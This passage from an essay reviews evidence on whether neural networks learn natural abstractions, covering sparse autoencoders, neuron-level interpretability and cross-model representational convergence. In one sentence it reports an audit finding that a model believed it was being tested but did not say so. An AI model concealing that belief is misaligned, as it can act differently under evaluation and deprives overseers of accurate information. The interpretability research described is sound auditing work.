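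However, the training tasks may already determine which concepts a network stores as directions. If most of a network's training consisted of questions about whether A and B differ, Johnston and Fusi's results suggest that it would store the answer in a form its output layer could read, however unnatural the concept. A defender of the theory could reply that real tasks aren't so contrived. On this view, most of what people or machines need to predict is some distance away, where only natural summaries have any influence, so most useful questions should be about those summaries. Nor would every task have to depend on natural concepts, as long as a reasonable minority did so in a simple way. When Johnston and Fusi trained a network on 15 tasks with flat boundaries and more than 45 of the jumbled grid tasks, its code for the five variables remained strongly linear.

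This reply turns the question of format into a testable question about tasks. A researcher could build an environment with known natural latents, train networks on different mixtures of tasks, and measure what share of the tasks must involve those latents before the networks give them consistent directions. If a small share is enough across many kinds of task, abstraction theory would help to explain which concepts become directions. If networks instead give directions to whichever variables their tasks involve most, a list of the tasks would predict the directions just as well without the theory.

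## Do sparse dictionaries recover a network's own concepts?

Abstraction theory can help explain which concepts a network learns only if researchers can identify those concepts. Since 2023 their main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, which produces a dictionary of directions that looks like an inventory of the network's concepts. If it is one, it should depend on what the network learned, and it should stay much the same when the autoencoder is retrained or given a larger dictionary. Researchers have tested all three predictions.

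### What the first dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues, who built the 2023 dictionaries, had one team member rate samples of activity without knowing whether each came from a neuron or a dictionary direction. The median neuron scored 0 on a scale that ran up to 14, meaning that he couldn't guess what it represented. The median dictionary direction scored 12, meaning that he had a confident, specific explanation that also fitted the direction's effect on the model's output.

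The effect on output is important because the autoencoder isn't trained on it. For example, one direction responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the direction is active. Removing this direction's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic. Holding a direction at a high value made the model write text that matched the direction's interpretation. Together, the 4,096 directions preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, and a dictionary of 131,072 directions preserved 94.5%.

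In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, with dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. One direction was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Claude claimed to be the bridge when they fixed that direction's activation at ten times its usual maximum.

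A supporter of abstraction theory could reasonably find this encouraging, since nobody had given the autoencoder a list of human concepts. Some directions stood for concepts that the researchers hadn't thought to look for. For example, the dictionary of 4,096 directions had three for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers worked out that it responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. This is a small success for Wentworth's December 2021 forecast that people would be able to use an AI's unfamiliar concepts.

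The sparsity of the dictionaries is no evidence for the theory, because training imposes it, either through the L1 penalty or, in the newer TopK autoencoders, by keeping only the k strongest directions for each input. But training can't guarantee that a sparse description will be accurate, so a good reconstruction is some evidence about the activations. It is harder to determine whether it is also evidence about what the network learned.

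### Dictionaries from networks that learned nothing

One test is to train the same autoencoder on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and with the same model before its first training step. As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for each token every time it appeared, so that the input had no consistent structure.

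A language model used examples to describe each of 100 directions sampled from each autoencoder. It then had to use the description to tell which highlighted tokens in other passages activated the direction. The scores for random networks were close to those for trained networks, and both were far above the control. Standard measures of reconstruction showed broadly the same pattern.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the dictionary's directions responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and they couldn't make much sense of the others. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone would supply.

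Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each direction. In trained networks, directions in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, whereas in the random networks they still respond mainly to one token or a few. Such a direction can be given a description like "the word *nature*", which is easy to write and check, so it earns a high score. The scoring method therefore rewards directions that are easy to describe, which a network can have without having learned anything.

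Part of the explanation is probably quite simple. Even in a network with random weights, each token starts out with the same vector every time it appears. A dictionary with one direction per token could therefore describe the input perfectly with a single active direction. Later layers add other material to this vector, but they don't erase it. Heap and colleagues show why a random layer can preserve sparse structure in general. If the input is a sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

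Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths z stay the same, so an autoencoder can find the same features again. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that these steps can preserve sparse structure and some that they can amplify it, but they did not settle which effect is larger in language models.

The tokenizer's vocabulary weakens the claim that nobody gave the method a list of human concepts. Many tokens are whole words, and people invented those words to mark distinctions they cared about. If the method finds a direction that responds to the token "tree", it has recovered a human concept that was already in the vocabulary.

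Recognisable directions are weak evidence that a network learned natural abstractions, since an untrained network also has plenty of them. This doesn't count against the existence of natural abstractions, because the theory says that the structure is in the world, and the structure found in a random network most likely comes from the text. But people wrote the text, so finding human concepts in it doesn't show that another kind of mind would have arrived at them independently.

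The random-network control does not undermine two kinds of evidence. The first is the abstract directions in later layers of trained networks, which respond to many different words with a common theme. The second is the effect of directions on output, which the control doesn't address because a random network makes no useful predictions. The Golden Gate Bridge direction is good evidence of both kinds.

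### Same network, different seed

An autoencoder also starts from its own random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model and training data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. They paired each direction in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They called a direction shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights and by decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

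When Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 directions each on Pythia 160M, only 42% of the directions appeared in both. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 directions, the figure was 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared directions were intelligible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the corresponding direction in the second dictionary was almost unrelated to it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as the list of features the model truly uses.

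Every run used the same language model, so the disagreement shows that a single run misses some of the model's concepts or finds some that aren't there. It doesn't show that the model lacks definite concepts. The figures also depend on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older L1 penalty than with TopK, and earlier studies with smaller L1 dictionaries had reported that over 90% of directions were shared.

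In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 directions, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each direction reappeared. The average was about 75%, but few directions were close to it. Many appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

Removing stable directions damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable directions for every stable one because unstable ones are active less often. The two groups also differ in content. Automatic descriptions of unstable directions mention a substring (a fragment of a word) 39% of the time and phrases 4% of the time. For stable directions, the figures are 11% and 32%.

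Even the unstable directions aren't arbitrary. Taken together, they occupy much the same region of activation space in each run, and the runs differ in how they divide that region into directions. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose one dictionary describes a three-dimensional space with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1),

and another uses

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔).

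The directions within each set are perpendicular to each other and span the whole space. But the cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is never above ⅔, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two dictionaries have no matching directions. Concepts that need several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays, could easily produce such disagreement, because no one choice of axes is correct.

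Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more reproducible. Some tie the directions to examples in the data, and others order them so that the first few must give a rough reconstruction, which later ones refine. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from many runs, removed duplicates and built new dictionaries from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones.

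A supporter of abstraction theory should therefore count only the stable directions. This makes the list shorter but more credible, especially since the stable directions are also the more meaningful ones. Stability alone doesn't show that the network learned a concept, though, because directions for single tokens in a random network might be just as stable.

### How long should the list be?

Researchers have to choose a dictionary's size in advance, and the size changes which concepts they find. Bricken and colleagues found one direction for base64 in a dictionary of 512 directions, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred directions that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. They called this *feature splitting* and conjectured that the network has a fixed set of true features, which smaller dictionaries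 summarise.

Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that no dictionary size is canonical. They found that a larger dictionary contains some directions with new information and others that rearrange what a smaller one already had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, which split a direction for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist" and "Germany". If larger dictionaries contain finer concepts, and those concepts can themselves be split, there's no obvious point at which to stop splitting them.

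The sparsity penalty can distort concepts as well as divide them. Suppose a network represents a dog as the sum of a direction for animals and a perpendicular direction for dogs, each at strength 1. Using both directions gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single direction halfway between them rebuilds the same vector at strength √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. With enough room in the dictionary, the autoencoder can reduce its penalty on every dog by using the combined direction and leaving the animal direction at zero. The "animal" direction then responds to animals other than dogs, a category that seems unlikely to be a natural abstraction. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar result from 2024, in which a direction for words beginning with L can fail to respond to "lion" because "lion" has its own direction.

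The strongest reply so far is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026). It assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a fixed list of M, and that the atoms occur in rich enough combinations. It then proves that any shorter list that still describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K directions for some activations.

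They explain the idea using the example of a person who looks out of the window each day at a tree beside a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, she might coin a single word for the pair. But then she would need two words for a tree on its own, the coined one and another to cancel the sidewalk. Once trees and sidewalks also appear separately, it is better to have a word for each.

A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold all the atoms. If the researcher chooses the sparsity well, such a dictionary should keep the most common atoms and leave out the rare ones, so many of its directions should survive in every larger dictionary. The theory also allows for splitting, but predicts that a general concept that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once there is room for both it and the specific concepts.

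Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn passages of text into embeddings, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't look for sparsity, mostly produced no shared directions and never more than 15%. For word prefixes, places and biological species, the two largest sizes were best at recovering both general and specific concepts. In some cases, though, a general concept vanished and came back.

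These results make feature splitting look much less damaging, at least for embedding models. They don't yet show the same inside a model that writes text. The atoms are also an assumption of the theorems, so the proofs can't establish that a network has them. A 70% survival rate doesn't mean that the other 30% are atoms too.

The more interesting result for abstraction theory is what Peng and colleagues call a rigidity principle. Efficient sparse descriptions seem to be pushed toward the same concepts, and they suggest that this may be why nearly all human languages have words for things like "river", "knee" and "red". This is very close to Wentworth's claim of convergence, but the argument doesn't involve distance or noise, and an atom doesn't have to be recoverable from several parts of a system. In the earlier example with shared bits, the private noise bit N1 could be an atom if a network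 represented it, but it could never belong to a natural latent. Sparse coding may be a reason for minds to agree that has little to do with natural latents, unless abstraction theory can explain why minds should use sparse codes.

### Could the theory predict sparsity?

Wentworth has hinted at such an explanation once. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, he mentions commutative diagrams, which are diagrams in which two routes from the same start lead to the same result. The gas in the box gives an example. A physicist can simulate every ball for an hour and then add up their energies, or she can add up the energies now and rely on the total staying the same. If f is the detailed simulation, s is the summary and F is the rule for updating the summary, the diagram commutes when

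s(f(x)) = F(s(x)).

A good abstraction should satisfy something like this, because otherwise reasoning with the summary would give wrong answers. Wentworth writes that commutative diagrams applied to neural networks have some surprising approximate solutions, "like e.g. sparse activations".

In the post, he doesn't give a derivation, say which diagram he has in mind, or estimate how good the approximation is. He adds that none of his tools so far addresses the core problem of how a network comes to represent the structure of an environment.

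A simple case (not Wentworth's) suggests how a derivation might go. A layer that sets negative numbers to zero can process two signals separately and then add the results, or add the signals first and then process the sum. If the signals are 3 and −2 and reach the same neuron, the first method gives 3 + 0 = 3 and the second gives 1. If they reach different neurons, as (3, 0) and (0, −2), both methods give (3, 0). When each signal involves only a few neurons, two signals seldom share one, so the methods nearly always give the same result. Sparse activity would then approximately satisfy the requirement that a network can handle several things at once without mixing them up.

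If Wentworth has a proper derivation, it would be useful but limited as evidence. Sparse codes were familiar long before abstraction theory. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used them to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Worrall's test wouldn't rule them out as evidence just because they were already known, but this kind of sparsity would follow from the way networks combine signals, and might appear even if the world had no natural abstractions. It might also be sparsity in the activity of neurons rather than in a dictionary.

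### Where the method stands in late 2026

The case for sparse autoencoders began with the observation that single neurons are hard to interpret, which several researchers were disputing by late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published in October, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early examples and that neurons never mixed unrelated functions very much. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, he estimates that about 90% of the cases in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then tested a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through its expert layers, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

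*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests why neurons had seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Researchers usually studied what makes a neuron active, whereas Shone and Dunlap studied what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". They found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Part 2 reports that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, although they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

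Sources disagree somewhat about how sparse the neurons are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it needs about twenty times as many for each token.

This work may be better evidence for abstraction theory than the dictionaries were. Nobody used a sparsity penalty to choose the neurons, so a penalty can't explain why they are recognisable. And if a model predicts almost as well with most of its neurons switched off, that is evidence that the network's own computation is sparse, which a sparse dictionary can't provide. The work also supports Wentworth's complaint that researchers choose a unit of analysis because it's convenient, though his complaint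 covers neurons too.

The large laboratories have meanwhile turned to more immediate problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed mainly to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work that could help with safety at once or within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and cases of unwanted behaviour need investigating now. Changing priorities for these reasons does not show that the dictionaries were wrong.

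*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that doesn't use a dictionary. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words, and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

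Because such a tool produces its output in words, the fact that we can read that output doesn't show that a network's concepts are human ones. Its errors might be more informative. If the second copy could rebuild nearly everything from a short description in ordinary English, human language would cover most of what the network represents. Concepts that people don't have might be found in any large part that the copy couldn't rebuild, however long and careful the description.

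## Why do separately trained networks learn similar features?

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different networks, and even other kinds of minds, would arrive at the same concepts. A complete list of one network's concepts would not show whether this is true. Researchers have compared hundreds of pairs of networks and found at least a little similarity in most of them. The degree of similarity depends heavily on the measure used, and there are several ways to explain it without natural abstractions.

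### How to compare two networks

Since the neurons of separately trained networks don't correspond by number, researchers compare networks in four main ways.

The most common way to compare two networks is to check whether they treat the same inputs as similar. A researcher feeds n inputs to each network and computes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives a table of similarities called a kernel. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two whole tables. The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares only each input's k nearest neighbours. For example, suppose the two inputs nearest to "dog" are "cat" and "wolf" in one network, and "wolf" and "fox" in the other. The networks share one neighbour out of two, so "dog" scores 0.5, and the overall score is the average over all inputs. Unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1). A high score shows that the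 networks arrange inputs alike, but not which features produce the arrangement. One network might put dogs near wolves because both have fur, and another because writers mention them together.

*Model stitching* runs the first layers of one network, passes the activations through a small trained layer, and feeds the result into the later layers of another network. If the combined network performs well, the first network's activations contain information that the second can use once converted. But researchers train the connecting layer to do this conversion, so good performance doesn't show that the networks share features. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which networks agreed in function even though their internal representations did not line up.

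Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder on each network and pair up dictionary directions that are active on the same text. This is the only one of the four methods that compares individual concepts, but faults in the dictionaries affect the comparison, and the dictionaries change with the random seed even when the network stays the same. Finally, researchers can learn a function that translates one network's activations into the other's. If this works without any matched examples, the two sets of activations must have nearly the same shape, whatever the cause.

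### Pictures and captions

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. Models that did well on a varied set of visual tasks represented photographs of places in similar ways, while weaker models differed more from one another.

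They then compared vision models with language models. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models. For each picture and its caption, they counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Most of the vision models had not been trained on text, and the language models had not been trained on pictures, but the neighbours still matched more often than chance. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched the vision models more closely. This is evidence against the idea that a network's concepts are only quirks of its input format.

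The agreement was far from complete, however. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that about 16% of neighbours matched, compared with 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of large differences still to be explained.

They also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under ideal conditions, such a network represents the similarity of a and b by their pointwise mutual information,

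PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If a and b occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. If every event produced exactly one picture and one caption, and neither lost any information, pictures would occur together with the same probabilities as their captions. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on captions would then end up with the same kernel.

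This argument relies heavily on the assumption that no information gets lost. A caption that omits a car's colour violates it, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that a reviewer gave to Huh and colleagues. They accept that missing information limits agreement between networks, and found that more detailed captions increase agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem, in which networks for different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training pairs relate the same states of the world. The researchers also trained a text encoder with only 109 million parameters that aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size. So agreement depends on the networks' capability, but also heavily on their training objective.

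### Does the trend survive a better measurement?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models might look more alike even if they aren't. The first is width. When there are many neurons and few inputs, unrelated kernels look similar by chance, which inflates CKA, a common similarity measure, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. The second is depth, because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, and even if no layers truly matched, the highest of 768 chance scores would probably be higher than the highest of 100. Capable models tend to be both wide and deep, so both effects would make them look more alike, as the hypothesis predicts.

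Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they take the score τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score s as

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

with anything below τ counted as zero. If τ were 0.20, for example, a raw score of 0.36 would become 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20.

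Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and the upward trend largely disappeared. The nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

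Koepke and colleagues think that even this is too generous. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to any one of them are the nearest 1%, and may not be very similar to it. If the only two boats in the collection are a canoe and an oil tanker, both networks will probably pair them for lack of anything closer. As the researchers added more pictures and captions, up to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but it means that fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, stayed strongly aligned in the same test. Agreement between vision and language also stayed stable when the researchers always compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten.

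The pattern suggests that vision and language models form similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model might retrieve another car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same make. On a standard set of labelled photographs, longer captions improved agreement between the two kinds of model only up to about 100–250 words, so poor captions don't explain the difference. Six language models ordered the items within a category almost identically, which shows that they represent fine detail consistently, though in a different arrangement from vision models.

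Researchers still disagree about whether models keep converging as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that agreement with vision models levelled off in the recent ones when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. On the two older measures of language modelling, the trend towards greater agreement partly continued. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models if the image captions are clean and informative. But both studies found that vision and language models agree much less with each other than with models of their own kind.

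Abstraction theory is consistent with the networks' agreement on broad categories but isn't much needed to explain it, since nearly everyone would expect two competent networks to tell cars from cats. A defender of the theory might still welcome the result, because the theory is about information that matters at a distance, and "this is a car" matters in more places than the camera angle does. But the make of a car also matters far from the car, for example to its price, and the vision models didn't organise their pictures around it.

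### Matching individual features

The neighbour scores don't show whether two networks share particular concepts. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries from eight pairs of language models in the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They paired each direction in one dictionary with the direction in the other whose activity was most strongly correlated with it across the same tokens, then tested whether the paired directions were arranged alike. For instance, if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their partners should be close together in the other. In the middle layers, the paired directions were arranged much more alike than randomly paired ones.

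This is good evidence that when two language models share features, they also share relations between them, but it doesn't estimate how many features they share. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs of features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs with a keyword in common among their most activating tokens. They also removed cases in which several features had the same partner. These steps are reasonable for studying how matched features are arranged, and removing the pairs that responded to punctuation, spaces or padding raised the scores considerably. But the steps exclude most of the features that might count against universality. The models are also closely related. One comparison is between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and another is between two sizes of Pythia trained on the same text.

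The share of matching features depends on how a match is defined. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a study of language models before and after some of their weights are removed, uses three definitions. The first counts a direction as matched if its closest partner in the other dictionary is similar enough. The second also requires the direction to be its partner's own closest match. The third builds one-to-one pairs, starting with the most similar. Suppose that three directions in dictionary A have the same closest partner in dictionary B, and that all three are similar enough to it. All three match under the first definition but only one does under the second, so the match rate drops from 100% to 33%. Feature splitting, which *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists among the known faults of sparse dictionaries, would produce such cases.

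A different approach, described in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), is to train a single dictionary of 32,768 directions on four language models together, using small adapters to convert their activations into a shared format. For the same input, each model activates 32 directions, and any two models share about 24 of them. The overlap was no lower for a fifth model, OLMo, which the researchers had left out when they trained the dictionary. One direction responds to nationalities in all five models.

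This result is impressive for anyone who wants tools that work across models, but it is weaker evidence of convergence because the adapters are designed to align the models. After a modest amount of training, they can express several models' activations in one vocabulary, but the models might not have arrived at that vocabulary on their own.

### Translation without a phrasebook

The embedding translator avoids this problem better than the shared dictionary does, although Wentworth thought it was probably irrelevant when a LessWrong reader raised it with him. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave their program a million embeddings from each of two models. The two models had embedded different passages, and the program had no information about which embeddings had similar meanings.

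Translating between two models' embeddings could work like matching towns on two maps without reading their names. If each map shows three towns, and the distances between them are 3, 4 and 5 miles, the distances are enough to match the towns. If all three distances were equal, there would be six possible matchings and no way to choose between them. A million embeddings can form a very irregular shape, so if two models produce nearly the same shape, there may be only one good way to align them.

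The program learns to do this by converting each embedding into a shared intermediate format and then into the other model's format. Its training imposes several requirements. Translated embeddings must pass as real to a second network trained to tell the two apart. An embedding translated there and back must return to where it started, and passages that were similar before translation must remain similar afterwards. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of these requirements, translation between the two models they tested failed completely.

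They tested it on batches of 8,192 unseen passages, and counted how often the translated embedding was closer to the right passage's embedding than to any other. Here are four of the results:

| Translation | Right passage ranked first | Average rank of the right passage (out of 8,192) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR, question-and-answer text | 99% | 1.2 |
| E5 to GTR, question-and-answer text | 82% | 2.6 |
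| GTR to E5, medical records | 1% | 1,414 |
| GTE to CLIP, question-and-answer text | 0% | 3,233 |

Random guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096, so the translator was nearly perfect for some pairs of text models and close to useless for others on unfamiliar medical text. It also did poorly with CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions, although translation from Granite to CLIP worked 35% of the time.

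Jha and colleagues trained the translator from several random starting points and kept the best run, because this type of training is unstable. That instability means the shared shape is hard to find. But keeping the best run can't explain the successes, because a wrong alignment would put the right passage first only about once in 8,192 tries, and no plausible number of runs would produce 99% by luck.

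Three of the models, GTE, E5 and Stella, are built on the same earlier model, BERT. Among those three, the unmodified embeddings already ranked the right passage first at least 99% of the time. Their similarity presumably comes from BERT rather than from convergence. The informative cases are pairs like Granite and GTR, which are built on different earlier models, but even these learned mostly from text that people wrote. The translator was trained on a different million passages for each side, but the embedding models themselves may well have read many of the same web pages years earlier.

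So Wentworth seems too dismissive of the method, which does measure a shared structure. It is harder to dismiss a critic's worry that this structure might consist of word statistics rather than concepts. Jha and colleagues reply that translated embeddings of medical records still carry information about diseases, including some that the translator's training text never mentions. But for most pairs of models with different ancestors, the ten best guesses from the translated embeddings included a disease from the patient's record less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 75% when no translation was needed.

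### The features that don't recur

Evidence against universality is almost as old as evidence for it. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues found that some features did not recur across retrained copies of an image network. They also found that some groups of neurons covered the same small region of activation space in each copy but divided it up differently, so the copies would look similar if compared by region but different if compared by neuron.

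In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda chose a task simple enough to list every feature that a network might use. They trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, for example by adding numbers on a clock face. If the clock has 113 hours, a network can represent each hour as a point on a circle, going round the circle between 1 and 56 times as the hours run from 0 to 112. Any of these 56 frequencies works for addition, and a network typically uses several. There are about 3.8 million possible sets of five.

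Chughtai and colleagues argued that the networks consistently learned one general algorithm, with features from a family that can be predicted mathematically. But which of these features a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. The researchers called this mixed evidence for universality.

The difference between the networks' features counts against abstraction theory less than it might seem. Because 113 is prime, each frequency puts the 113 hours at 113 different points, so all 56 features contain the same information about the hour. The networks learned the same information but represented it differently, and the theory doesn't specify how information should be represented. The result is a bigger problem for using matching features as evidence for the theory. If two networks can use different features for the same concept, they might also use similar-looking features for different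 concepts.

Researchers may also be more inclined to look for features that match across networks. In *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic paper, said that finding what models have in common explains more than finding where they differ. Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the paper's four authors and co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, thinks the differences are more revealing. Isola's preference is a reasonable way to choose research topics, since physicists also look for laws that hold everywhere, but it makes the published literature a poor guide to what proportion of features recur. A random sample of features, chosen before anyone knows which ones have matches in other networks, would be a better guide.

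### Explanations that don't need natural abstractions

The simplest rival explanation is that networks learn similar features because people made their training data, much of which comes from the same internet. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. *Reality and Practice* makes a philosophical version of this argument. It accepts the evidence for convergence and the mathematics behind it, but points out that the mathematics only concerns which observations occur together. Vision and language might match because human practice connects them, in which case they would match differently if the practice changed.

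Networks may also end up with similar features because they learn in similar ways. Huh and colleagues themselves suggest three causes of convergence. One is that a network that must do many tasks has fewer ways to do them all, and only this cause has much to do with the world. The other two are that large networks are better at finding the best solution, if there is one, and that training favours simple solutions. Huh and colleagues also suggest a sociological cause, that researchers often try to build systems that think like people.

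*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows why a preference for economy could matter. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that responds to a series of actions with a series of observations. A machine that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 needs only two states, but it could also have four, two of them redundant. Cifuentes proved that for some behaviours, machines that produce exactly the same outputs can have hidden structures that don't correspond even approximately. But linear machines that are as small as possible and behave nearly the same also have nearly the same structure, with a difference at most proportional to the difference in their behaviour. So two networks could predict the same world equally well and still have dissimilar internal structures, unless something pushes both toward the same kind of economy.

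Abstraction theorists can accept that. Wentworth's explanation of tree neurons relied partly on limited capacity. The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, is mainly about how specific the shared pressures have to be. According to the post, learners with similar environments, pressures and aims arrive at similar concepts, but there needn't be a single set of concepts that the world favours. The post compares this to evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because they all had to swim fast through water. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and look nothing like sharks.

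The post's best example comes from work by Fort and a colleague on image classifiers. An imperceptible change to a photograph of an apple can make an ordinary classifier label it a toaster with high confidence. They built a classifier that processes each picture at several resolutions at once and is made to give consistent answers. Fooling it took changes that made sense to people. For example, a picture of an elephant had to become green and spiky before the classifier labeled it a dinosaur. On ordinary photographs, both classifiers seemed to have learned our concept of an elephant. When pictures were altered to fool them, only the second still did, because of how it was designed.

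One commenter, who works on natural abstractions, objected that the post doesn't explain clearly enough how convergent and natural abstractions differ. The commenter thinks the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use few resources, and that practically every mind faces both. The example of the classifiers could support either side. Consistency across resolutions could be an extra requirement that an engineer happened to add, or one faced by any creature that sees elephants from different distances. In the second case, the ordinary classifier may just have had too little experience of the world. The two hypotheses differ only if equally capable minds that use equally few resources still settle on different concepts because of some more specific pressure.

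*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* treats such differences as central. An *Umwelt* is the part of the world that an organism can sense and has a use for. Bees, unlike us, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers and can't see red. On this view, two systems share representations where their senses, goals and resources overlap. Where these differ, each system's representations may be well adapted to its own circumstances. Some representations could still be universal. For example, vision, echolocation and whiskers all detect solid obstacles. But the hypothesis predicts that the features two systems don't share will usually be systematic and useful, not just noise.

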